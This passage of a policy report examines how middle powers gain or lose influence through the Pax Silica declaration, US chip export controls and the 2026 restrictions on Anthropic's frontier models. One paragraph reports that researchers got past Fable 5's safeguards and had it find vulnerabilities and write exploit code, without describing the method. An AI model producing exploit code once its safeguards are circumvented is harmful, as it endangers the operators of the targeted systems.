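The signatories then affirm that protecting both is "a shared endeavor". They give no list of products, technical threshold or procedure for deciding whether an item qualifies. Frontier models would easily fit the first definition, since a model is software whose theft could give a military advantage. But two governments could accept the same wording and still disagree about whether a particular chip-making machine qualifies.

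The real work is left to working groups. The declaration itself only contains a resolve to create them. The State Department's introduction names five *proposed* groups:

1. pro-innovation policy frameworks;
2. adoption of AI in key sectors;
3. supply-chain cooperation across all the layers of AI;
4. safe harbors and supply-chain security hubs;
5. AI security and resilience.

Neither the declaration nor the introduction specifies who will chair the groups, how they will make decisions, or whether members outside the ten may join. These details matter to a middle power, which could influence what "pro-innovation" means by chairing the group on policy frameworks but not by merely receiving its papers.

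Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) explains that the US government has called AI "super intelligence" since President Trump signed an executive order renaming it. The declaration signed by the ten countries uses the new term, with a footnote adding that for "some participants", whom it does not name, the term refers to artificial intelligence. The footnote is the only visible sign in the document that the signatories wanted different things. It seems to be the result of a negotiation in which partners accepted the US term in the main text and kept their own in the footnote.

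The agreement's text is loose enough that each government can describe it to suit its own public. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, the head of Israel's AI directorate describes the agreement as an example of "Collaborative Sovereignty", a phrase that does not appear in the text.

### Who did not sign, and how China reacted

More than half of Pax Silica's members were not among the ten. The EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway, Sweden, the Philippines, Kazakhstan, Panama, Argentina, Chile and Costa Rica did not sign. The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", although Qatar, the UAE and India had not signed the founding text in December. Going by the known dates, the ten appear to be simply the first ten countries to join.

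That would make the gap a matter of seniority, and Helberg did not treat it as a split. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. On 3 December, however, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still reported ten signatories. Bureaucracy Times is a minor site and may not have checked for additions, so it is unclear whether the Europeans have signed. If they do, they will be accepting definitions that ten other governments have already settled.

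China objected the day after the signing. When asked whether the agreement could affect a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for that week, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the technology should benefit all humanity. She added that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, the US-funded broadcaster VOA reported. Her objection to closed groupings would also apply to the talks China was about to hold with the United States, which admit no other country.

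The declaration does not mention China, but its signatories refer to "economic coercion" and "non-market policies", phrases Western officials routinely use about Chinese trade practice. When Pax Silica launched in 2025, the State Department said it was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies" and not to isolate any country, according to VOA. Chinese commentators have instead appealed to the partners' doubts. Ding Chun, who directs the Center for European Studies at Fudan University, told the Global Times in June that Europe might face American rules on chips and AI equipment that reach beyond US borders, and might have to buy more American technology. The source is partisan, but the Dutch government has since had reason to worry about this.

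### What members have received so far

ASML is the Netherlands' best bargaining asset. In early December 2026 the US Congress was adding the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The act would further restrict ASML from selling one class of chip-making machine to Chinese customers and from servicing those machines. The Dutch government strongly opposes these provisions. The Netherlands has been a member of Pax Silica since June, but it is still arguing against the provisions from outside Congress, in the same position as France, which criticised Pax Silica.

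So signing has not protected a member from American decisions about its leading company, at least in this case. The Dutch may have had a better hearing in private because they signed, but there is no public evidence of it. Whether membership makes it easier to buy chips depends on US export rules, including the chip rule of November 2026.

The benefits are mostly practical, and most go to a single country. At the June summit Helberg announced a system to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama, a joint economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, and a training programme with Stanford University. He also held a three-way economic dialogue with Israel and the UAE. He told Jewish Insider that he considers it an achievement that Israel and Qatar, whose relations are deeply hostile, signed the same document. A small state may value an introduction of that kind more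 than a clause about overcapacity.

Funding has lagged behind the announcements. In June, Jewish Insider reported a $50 million US commitment to the shipping platform. By 12 August, the wording quoted in PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) was that the State Department "seeks to commit up to" that sum, working with Congress. The project would begin as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities and spread to other members if it worked. In December, Bureaucracy Times was still asking how Washington would finance and monitor both the project and a proposed $250 million fund.

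The Philippines is a member but must take further steps before it benefits. It appears on the membership lists, but in November 2026 it had not yet signed a separate framework agreement, which its Board of Investments expected it to sign before the end of the year. Its plans centre on an industrial hub of about 1,620 hectares at New Clark City, which would be the first site developed in any member country. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that critics fear the project will displace farming and fishing communities. The people living near the site have the most at stake in this agreement but no seat in any of the groups.

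The Lowy Institute judged the founding summit "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation" and thought this vagueness gave Australia a chance to shape the initiative before its design was fixed. This is a fair argument for joining early, and the ten early members did get to write the San Francisco text. But that text is still vague, and the chance to shape the initiative will have been valuable only if the working groups produce rules that the US government also follows.

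### A core group for advanced AI?

In January 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues tried to design an admission rule. Their memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, proposed splitting the AI summits into two tracks. Its 30 authors included Chinese, European and North American academics and Google DeepMind staff, though not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

Track 1 would cover the governance of the most advanced systems and include a core group of leading countries and the leading AI companies. Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest and be open to a much wider set of countries. The two tracks were meant to stop the summits from drifting into every subject connected with AI, since no other forum concentrated on the most capable models. The proposal also attributed the early summits' success partly to the hosts' understanding of advanced AI, which later hosts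 might lack.

The core group would draw on its members' "expertise and technological leadership". The suggested tests are national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over developers of state-of-the-art systems, a concentration of expert talent, "and/or" regulatory frameworks that exist or are under development. The "and/or" leaves unclear how many tests a country must pass. If it must pass all of them, the core group is the United States, China and perhaps the United Kingdom. If one is enough, Kenya could claim a place based on its draft rules for AI providers. The memo does not make clear who would set the criteria or review them.

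Track 1 countries would have much more power than Track 2 countries. Only they could bid to host a summit, and they would vote on the bids and set the agenda for advanced AI. A steering committee drawn from them could propose which countries to invite to Track 2. The host, itself a Track 1 country, would set the Track 2 agenda. Velasco and colleagues also recommend concentrating political declarations on Track 1. The leading AI companies would belong to the core, possibly as observers, so a company such as OpenAI could be closer to the negotiation than a country such as Brazil.

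For some decisions, technological leadership is a good test for admission. A promise to pause a training run, or to report a dangerous capability before release, means little unless it comes from a government with authority over the developer. An agreement on such promises therefore needs every state that hosts one of these developers, but it can work without the others.

Leadership is a much weaker test for deciding whose problems get discussed. It measures a country's ability to create a risk, not how exposed other countries are to it. A government that has to deal with AI-assisted attacks on its hospitals knows things about deployment that a laboratory's home government may not. The test also favours countries that already lead, and they have an interest in rules that preserve their lead. A better design would match admission to the decision. Countries that must carry out a commitment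 would negotiate it, and countries that must live with the consequences would help set the agenda and could object before adoption. The memo goes part of the way by recommending regular contact with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes, but that contact would not include a vote.

Governments went the other way in any case, and opened the Paris summit a month later to many more signatories.

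### How a decision rule changes the value of a seat

Suppose a core group voted, with 75 votes for the United States, 15 for China and 10 for a bloc of all other countries. These numbers are only an illustration, since no AI body votes this way. The weights for the United States and China match their estimated shares of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers.

The bloc's ten votes out of a hundred may give it more or less than a tenth of the power. The Banzhaf index measures power better than vote share does. For each voter, it counts the winning combinations of voters that would lose without that voter. A voter's share of power is its count divided by the total for all voters.

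If a decision needs 80 votes, three combinations win. The United States and China together have 90 votes, and the United States and the bloc have 85. Both members of each pair are critical. All three together have 100, but only the United States is critical, since either of the others could leave without changing the result. The United States is critical three times, and China and the bloc once each, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The bloc is as powerful as China, with two-thirds as many votes.

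| Votes needed | Winning combinations | United States | China | Bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | US and China; US and bloc; all three | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 90 | US and China; all three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 100 | All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When a decision needs 90 votes, the bloc's ten votes give it no power, because the United States and China can win without it and neither can win with only the bloc's support. When a decision needs all 100 votes, everyone must agree, so the bloc has as much power as the United States. A small member has power only if some winning combination would fail without its votes, so a stricter rule can either reduce or increase that power.

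If the bloc splits into two halves with 5 votes each and the requirement is again 80, the United States needs only one of them, because 75 and 5 make 80. The same calculation now gives the United States a share of 7/10, and China and the two halves 1/10 each. The halves together keep the 1/5 they had as a bloc, while China's share falls. Splitting still weakens the bloc, but the index doesn't show this because it measures how often a vote is decisive, not what the voter can get for it. A united bloc could ask for early access to models, for example, in return for its ten votes, and the only competing offer would come from China. Two halves also compete with each other, so the United States can accept the offer from whichever half asks for less and leave the other with nothing.

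Unity matters even more if the requirement is 85, because the whole bloc can still give the United States a majority but neither half can do so alone.

The G7 comes closest to the last row of the table, because every leader agreed to every document at Évian. A G7 text therefore needs Canada's consent as much as America's. But if the United States doesn't want a G7 text, it can take the subject to a group it convenes itself, where Canada's G7 veto doesn't apply.

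A Pax Silica member can refuse to sign a declaration but, as far as is publicly known, cannot stop others from signing. Ten countries adopted the San Francisco Declaration although more than a dozen other members had not signed it. A small member of such a group has little influence alone and can gain more only by agreeing terms with others before Washington approaches them separately. The EU missed one chance to do this because Finland and Sweden joined Pax Silica before it signed. The United States therefore had some EU members in the group before it had to offer anything to the EU as a whole.

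## How does access to chips decide who is included?

The UN Scientific Panel estimates that countries other than the United States and China share only about a tenth of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Figures for individual countries are less reliable because sales records do not show where chips end up. Nvidia attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips run there, according to the 2025 statistics in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says most of the chips go straight to other countries. Malaysia has more physical infrastructure, with nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

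A country without chips cannot train a frontier model, which by a rough calculation takes about 29,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, running for 100 days. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that, so one chip completes about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Newer chips are faster, but the largest training runs are also well above the threshold.

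Running a finished model for a whole population also takes many chips. A country that lacks them has to send its users' requests to data centres under another government's jurisdiction. Testing needs fewer chips, but a government tester with no hardware of its own must use the developer's machines or rent cloud computing, on terms that someone else sets.

### How Washington ranks countries

US export rules cover the most advanced AI chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, because the factory uses American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, sorts foreign countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 is generally for close allies and partners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. Group D is for countries that raise specific concerns for the US, such as national security (D:1)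 and missile technology (D:4). D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out two BIS licensing tests for advanced AI chips, one based on the destination and one on the buyer. A seller needs a licence to ship to a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in one of the favoured groups A:5 and A:6. It also needs a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. The destination test covered about 40 countries before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Other countries do not vote on these lists, and BIS can move a country between groups by publishing a notice.

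### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with the AI Diffusion Rule, which ranked the world's countries in three tiers. The rule was meant to spread AI to buyers who raised no security concerns while keeping it from strategic competitors, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*.

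| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf states | A national cap of 790 million units of processing performance for 2025–2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
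| Bottom | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Licences refused as a rule |

The middle tier's cap would have been enough for one training run of the kind worked out above, with some chips to spare. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and companies that passed a security review could import more. Under the rule's published terms, a government could also double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington to align its technology controls with American ones.

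The tiers did not closely match political ties. The middle tier included 17 of the EU's 27 members, which split the single market in two. It also included five of the nine partners that later signed the San Francisco Declaration.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and from US partners and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. BIS never enforced it. Middle-tier governments were glad to be rid of the caps, but under a cap a government knows roughly how many chips it can count on. The system that followed has no national quotas and leaves far more to officials' judgement.

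### Renting what you may not buy

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. Renting those chips to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent was legal until November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

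The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule opened another gap in US chip controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). For about a year, the best American chips may have been going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance to stop this, according to South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Renting the chips remained possible for another five and a half months.

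### The remote-access rule, step by step

BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November 2026, the day ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. Its press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the text, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. The rule took effect on 19 November. The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), creates a worldwide licence requirement for chips in data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. It works like this:

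1. A company that wants to ship advanced chips to a data centre abroad must find out who uses its capacity and who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use.
2. The seller adds up the computing power available to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Sites that operate as a single pool count together. Indirect access counts as well, for instance through a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company.
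3. If the total is above 12 million units of "total processing performance", the seller needs a licence. BIS decides case by case, and has not explained which factors it will weigh.
4. The obligation stays with the chips after the sale. If an operator later rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips.
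5. Operators that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

Foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. The one notable exception is for recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, if the arrangement is reported to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The rule's legal basis is open to question. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that these arrangements were already illegal when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's capacity. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

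### What 12 million units means in chips

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so about 759 of them reach the limit of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750, taken from TechCrunch. Nvidia's later B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 of those reach the limit.

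At 40% of peak speed, 759 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, and about a year to reach the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. A Chinese developer that stays under the limit therefore cannot train a frontier model at one data centre quickly enough to be useful. It could rent a little computing power at each of many unconnected data centres, but training a single model across them would be very hard, and BIS would count them together if they were connected.

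Such a low limit also catches companies that are nowhere near the frontier. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much without a licence, as a low-volume order. Chip suppliers have been stricter still, warning smaller cloud companies that they will get no Nvidia processors if they rent even part of their capacity to Chinese firms, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Провайдеры, сдающие мощности Китаю, останутся без чипов Nvidia* (2026). The precaution is sensible for a supplier that would rather lose a customer than risk a penalty. But for a country trying to build its own cloud industry, the decisions of an American company's legal department can matter as much as the text of the rule.

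### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

The same rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. BIS cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning someone might pass the chips on to a prohibited user. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

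No licence is needed when the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The Straits Times expects this to produce a two-tier market in Singapore, where local operators apply for licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. The exemption makes sense if BIS trusts companies it can easily punish. But it makes new computing power in these five countries more likely to belong to American firms, so the share of chips located in a country will become a less reliable guide to how many its own companies control.

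BIS uses chip licences to influence other states' laws. When it considers an application for one of the five, it looks at how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. It will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and may respond with import restrictions or a lower place in the US ranking.

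In January 2026, BIS adopted case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Exports to Singapore can be subject to the same standard, although the conditions differ and Singaporean companies can apply for more advanced chips.

### The UAE's list and Israel's chip designers

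In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from country group D to group A:5. This would normally have ended the need for licences, but BIS kept the requirement and published a list of buyers who can import advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names them as the UAE's government agencies, eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the licence requirement as new, although it existed before the move.

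The two Emirati companies are on the list only provisionally. By 6 April 2027 they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for approval. Everyone else in the UAE needs a licence, although Legal 500 reports that BIS presumes it will approve their applications, a better starting point than the five countries have.

Israel's problem is with the chips its companies design. Most chip designers pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make their chips. Under the November rule, a foundry needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has individually approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". Only designers based in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5 can be authorized, and Israel is in neither group. The law firm Holland & Knight expects Israeli designers without individual approval to face immediate disruption. By the firm's description, a designer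 in the UAE would meet the location requirement.

The foundry TSMC has paused some shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checks the shipments for compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

| Country | Signed the San Francisco Declaration? | Position after 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | New licence requirement; US-headquartered recipients exempt |
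| Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil | No | The same as Singapore |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Earlier requirement kept; listed buyers exempt; approval presumed for others |
| Israel | Yes | Not among the five; designers need individual approval |

### What did signing buy Singapore?

Singapore joined Pax Silica at its founding, when the members loosely promised trusted partners access to AI technology. On the day Singapore signed a second declaration with the United States, Washington announced that Singapore would need licences for its chips. The written terms were the same as those for Brazil, a founder of China's rival organisation.

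The American case against Singapore has some basis. Megaspeed is accused of diverting restricted chips to customers in China, and the United States and Singapore are both investigating it. Large volumes of chips pass through Singapore on paper, which makes an address there useful to buyers with something to conceal. But Singapore's police and customs opened an investigation in February 2025, and American officials carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed that June. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests. That complaint complicates BIS's plan to judge Singapore's applications partly on cooperation.

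Singapore's government responded politely in public. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they do not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Wong offered to help with American checks on companies, but said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. He was more worried about the chips that local companies and data centres use than about chips in transit.

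Singapore did get a hearing quickly. On 17 November its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary who oversees export controls, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access". According to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, Teo said cooperation with Washington was still strong across a "whole range of areas". Malaysia, which has not signed Pax Silica, was at that point telling its data centres to comply and seeking clarification. Membership of Pax Silica may have helped Singapore get the meeting, but a long record of cooperation and a large American business presence would probably have been enough without it.

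So far, signing has not given Singapore better legal terms than non-members have. It could still help if BIS approves Singaporean applications faster than Malaysian ones. The rule is only weeks old in early December, so nobody outside the US government can tell whether it does.

The UAE did get better terms, but not because of what it signed. In the July rule, BIS justified the country's promotion by citing military cooperation, investment in the United States and controls on sensitive technology, and did not mention Pax Silica.

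### What the Gulf states paid

The UAE's terms originated in a deal struck in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the region. The United States would let advanced chips into the UAE, which would protect them from diversion and invest in American data centres. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* describes a commitment to match investment in AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States. The July 2026 rule also lists more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the American economy and help during Operation Epic Fury, a US military operation. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country.

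Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain. It promised to invest $600 billion in the United States in May 2025, and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion that November. The Commerce Department then authorised Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and G42 to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips or their equivalent. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

Few other middle powers could pay in this way. Kenya does not have a trillion dollars to invest, and a democracy with a large pension system cannot simply direct its savings towards American data centres. The Gulf states are still subject to the licensing system despite their investment. Private companies in the UAE that are not on the list have to apply through an advisory process that National Law Review calls "undefined", and they may benefit little in the near term.

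The condition on G42 and Core42, the UAE's two main AI firms, is probably the least comfortable for the country. If the firms become American companies to keep their chips, the US government will have more direct authority over them than it did before the deal. They can instead apply as Emirati companies, but that approval is decided case by case.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program for countries that cannot bargain on this scale. US companies form consortia to sell complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming. Each consortium proposes which countries to sell to, and the Commerce Department selects which packages get priority for government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

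The order's formal conditions apply to sellers, who must follow US export controls. The main request to buyers is that they take American products at every layer. The order is also meant to spread American "standards, and governance models". It directs officials to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulation and to examine foreign rules that hold back American products. A government that buys a package can therefore expect advice on its AI law.

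This may be a good deal for a country with little money and few engineers, since finance and technical help come with the chips. But once hospitals and ministries run on one supplier's chips, cloud and models, a government that wants stricter rules for that supplier cannot easily threaten to switch to another.

### Have chips brought a say over the rules?

Buyers have had some influence over American chip rules, mostly by objecting to them. Partners' protests helped end the Diffusion Rule, although the chip industry also wanted it gone and the two effects are impossible to separate. The UAE got its own classification changed, but not the classification system.

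Anyone, including a foreign government, can submit comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. In a narrow sense, this procedure is more open than Pax Silica's, which requires an invitation. But the rule is already in force, and BIS decides what to do with the comments.

A country that hosts data centres can write rules for them and inspect them, while a country that only rents computing power abroad has no comparable facilities to inspect. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that operators would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These disclosures would give Malaysia information that Washington also wants, and would make it easier for the government to argue that its chips are where they should be.

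There is no public sign that buying chips has given the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Singapore a part in deciding what frontier AI developers must test or disclose. Instead, buyers have mostly accepted American conditions on their customers, their export controls and, for G42 and Core42, possibly their nationality. A data centre gives its host country some bargaining power, because the host controls the land, electricity and permits, and an American company that has spent billions on a site cannot easily move it. But the chips wear out and fall behind within a few years, and the host then needs the US government's permission to replace them.

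## How does access to frontier models decide who is included?

A country with few chips can still use a frontier model, because the developer runs it in its own data centres and customers reach it over the internet. Anyone who pays can use most models this way. But in 2026 American companies began to hold back the models that were best at breaking into computer systems, and the US government increasingly helped decide who could use them. Allied governments ended up asking Washington for access to commercial models.

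### From Mythos Preview to the June directive

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers can use these flaws to break into systems, so a model that finds them quickly helps whoever has it first. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

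On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the countries, but Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* gives a list that the Financial Times got from an unnamed source. Seven of the countries listed are EU members (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the other seven are Switzerland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. With only fourteen countries, the list must be incomplete, but it does not look like the membership of Pax Silica. It includes Canada and France, which had stayed out of that initiative, and leaves out Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, which had all joined by January.

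The new partners were mostly companies and other organisations that run essential services or maintain widely used code. Anthropic said a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on the tax system of a country of five million people would not reach that scale, as an attack on a supplier of popular software easily could. The country still benefits when its suppliers repair their products, but nobody in the programme is checking the software that only that country uses.

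Anthropic released two more models on 9 June, both versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, but its older models kept working. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

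The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm also warns that companies might be using the two models indirectly, through products that send requests to Anthropic in the background and switch to its newest model automatically. A hospital abroad could therefore have lost a software function without ever dealing with Anthropic.

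The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. An unnamed senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

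The Trump administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Allied governments had no part in that dispute, but they lost access to the models too. Dean Ball, a policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote in a post on X that Kahn quotes that he could not tell whether the motive for cutting off access was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using American models.

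### What Anthropic promised to get its models back

Anthropic negotiated the end of the suspension with American officials. Co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Bloomberg sources cited by Fortune (2026). Nothing public suggests that a foreign government took part.

American users also regained access first. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. But on 30 June the company was still "coordinating with the government" about when Glasswing's other partners, including the foreign ones, could use Mythos 5 (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

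In the same post Anthropic promised the US government several things:

- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the government's evaluators;
- computing power for government testing and research;
- prompt warning of serious misuse, and threat reports before publication;
- help in developing a common security standard for the industry.

The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic made these commitments only to the US government, so the dispute left US officials with more information about future models than before and gave other governments nothing comparable.

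OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to the government's request to limit access to its own new models. In late June it released GPT-5.6 in three versions to "a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step and expected a broader release within weeks. Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that his newspaper, The National, asked the State Department whether the administration's recent moves contradicted Pax Silica. A representative answered that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was built on that understanding. If so, its members had agreed to an arrangement in which Washington could withhold the most valuable part of the technology.

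### What the G7 leaders published, and what unnamed sources reported

The Évian summit took place on 15–17 June, in the middle of the suspension. On the last day, about a dozen technology executives joined the leaders for a closed lunch, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

The G7 leaders published little on frontier models. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes two relevant passages. In one, the leaders agree on sharing data, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. In the other, they rely on the G7's cyber expert group to improve the exchange of information about recent developments in frontier AI, "as appropriate". They do not promise anyone access to a model in either passage. French president Emmanuel Macron went further in public, saying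 he expected progress in the coming weeks on broadening access to leading American models.

All other details of the plan come from anonymous sources. Three diplomats told Reuters that the leaders had discussed access to advanced US models for selected "trusted partners", according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One said that several countries had raised the idea on the sidelines of the opening dinner, mainly with Lutnick. Another said that the trusted partners could be countries or companies. In its statement, the White House mentioned only "an open line of communication with our allies" and its continuing security concerns.

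The accounts of the lunch are also second-hand. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, two people told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis had called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards. One of the two said Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, on a trade in chips and critical components that excluded China, and on the risks of cyber attacks and bioterrorism. That person and a third said Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Carney's office did not respond to CNBC. The headline's "Canada said yes" is an overstatement, because agreeing that a country could lead a coalition does not mean joining it.

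OpenAI described Altman's proposal as an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and offer impartial analysis of risks. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said on the record that leaders from outside the United States had accepted that it could play the lead role in setting standards, though he had an obvious interest in that being true.

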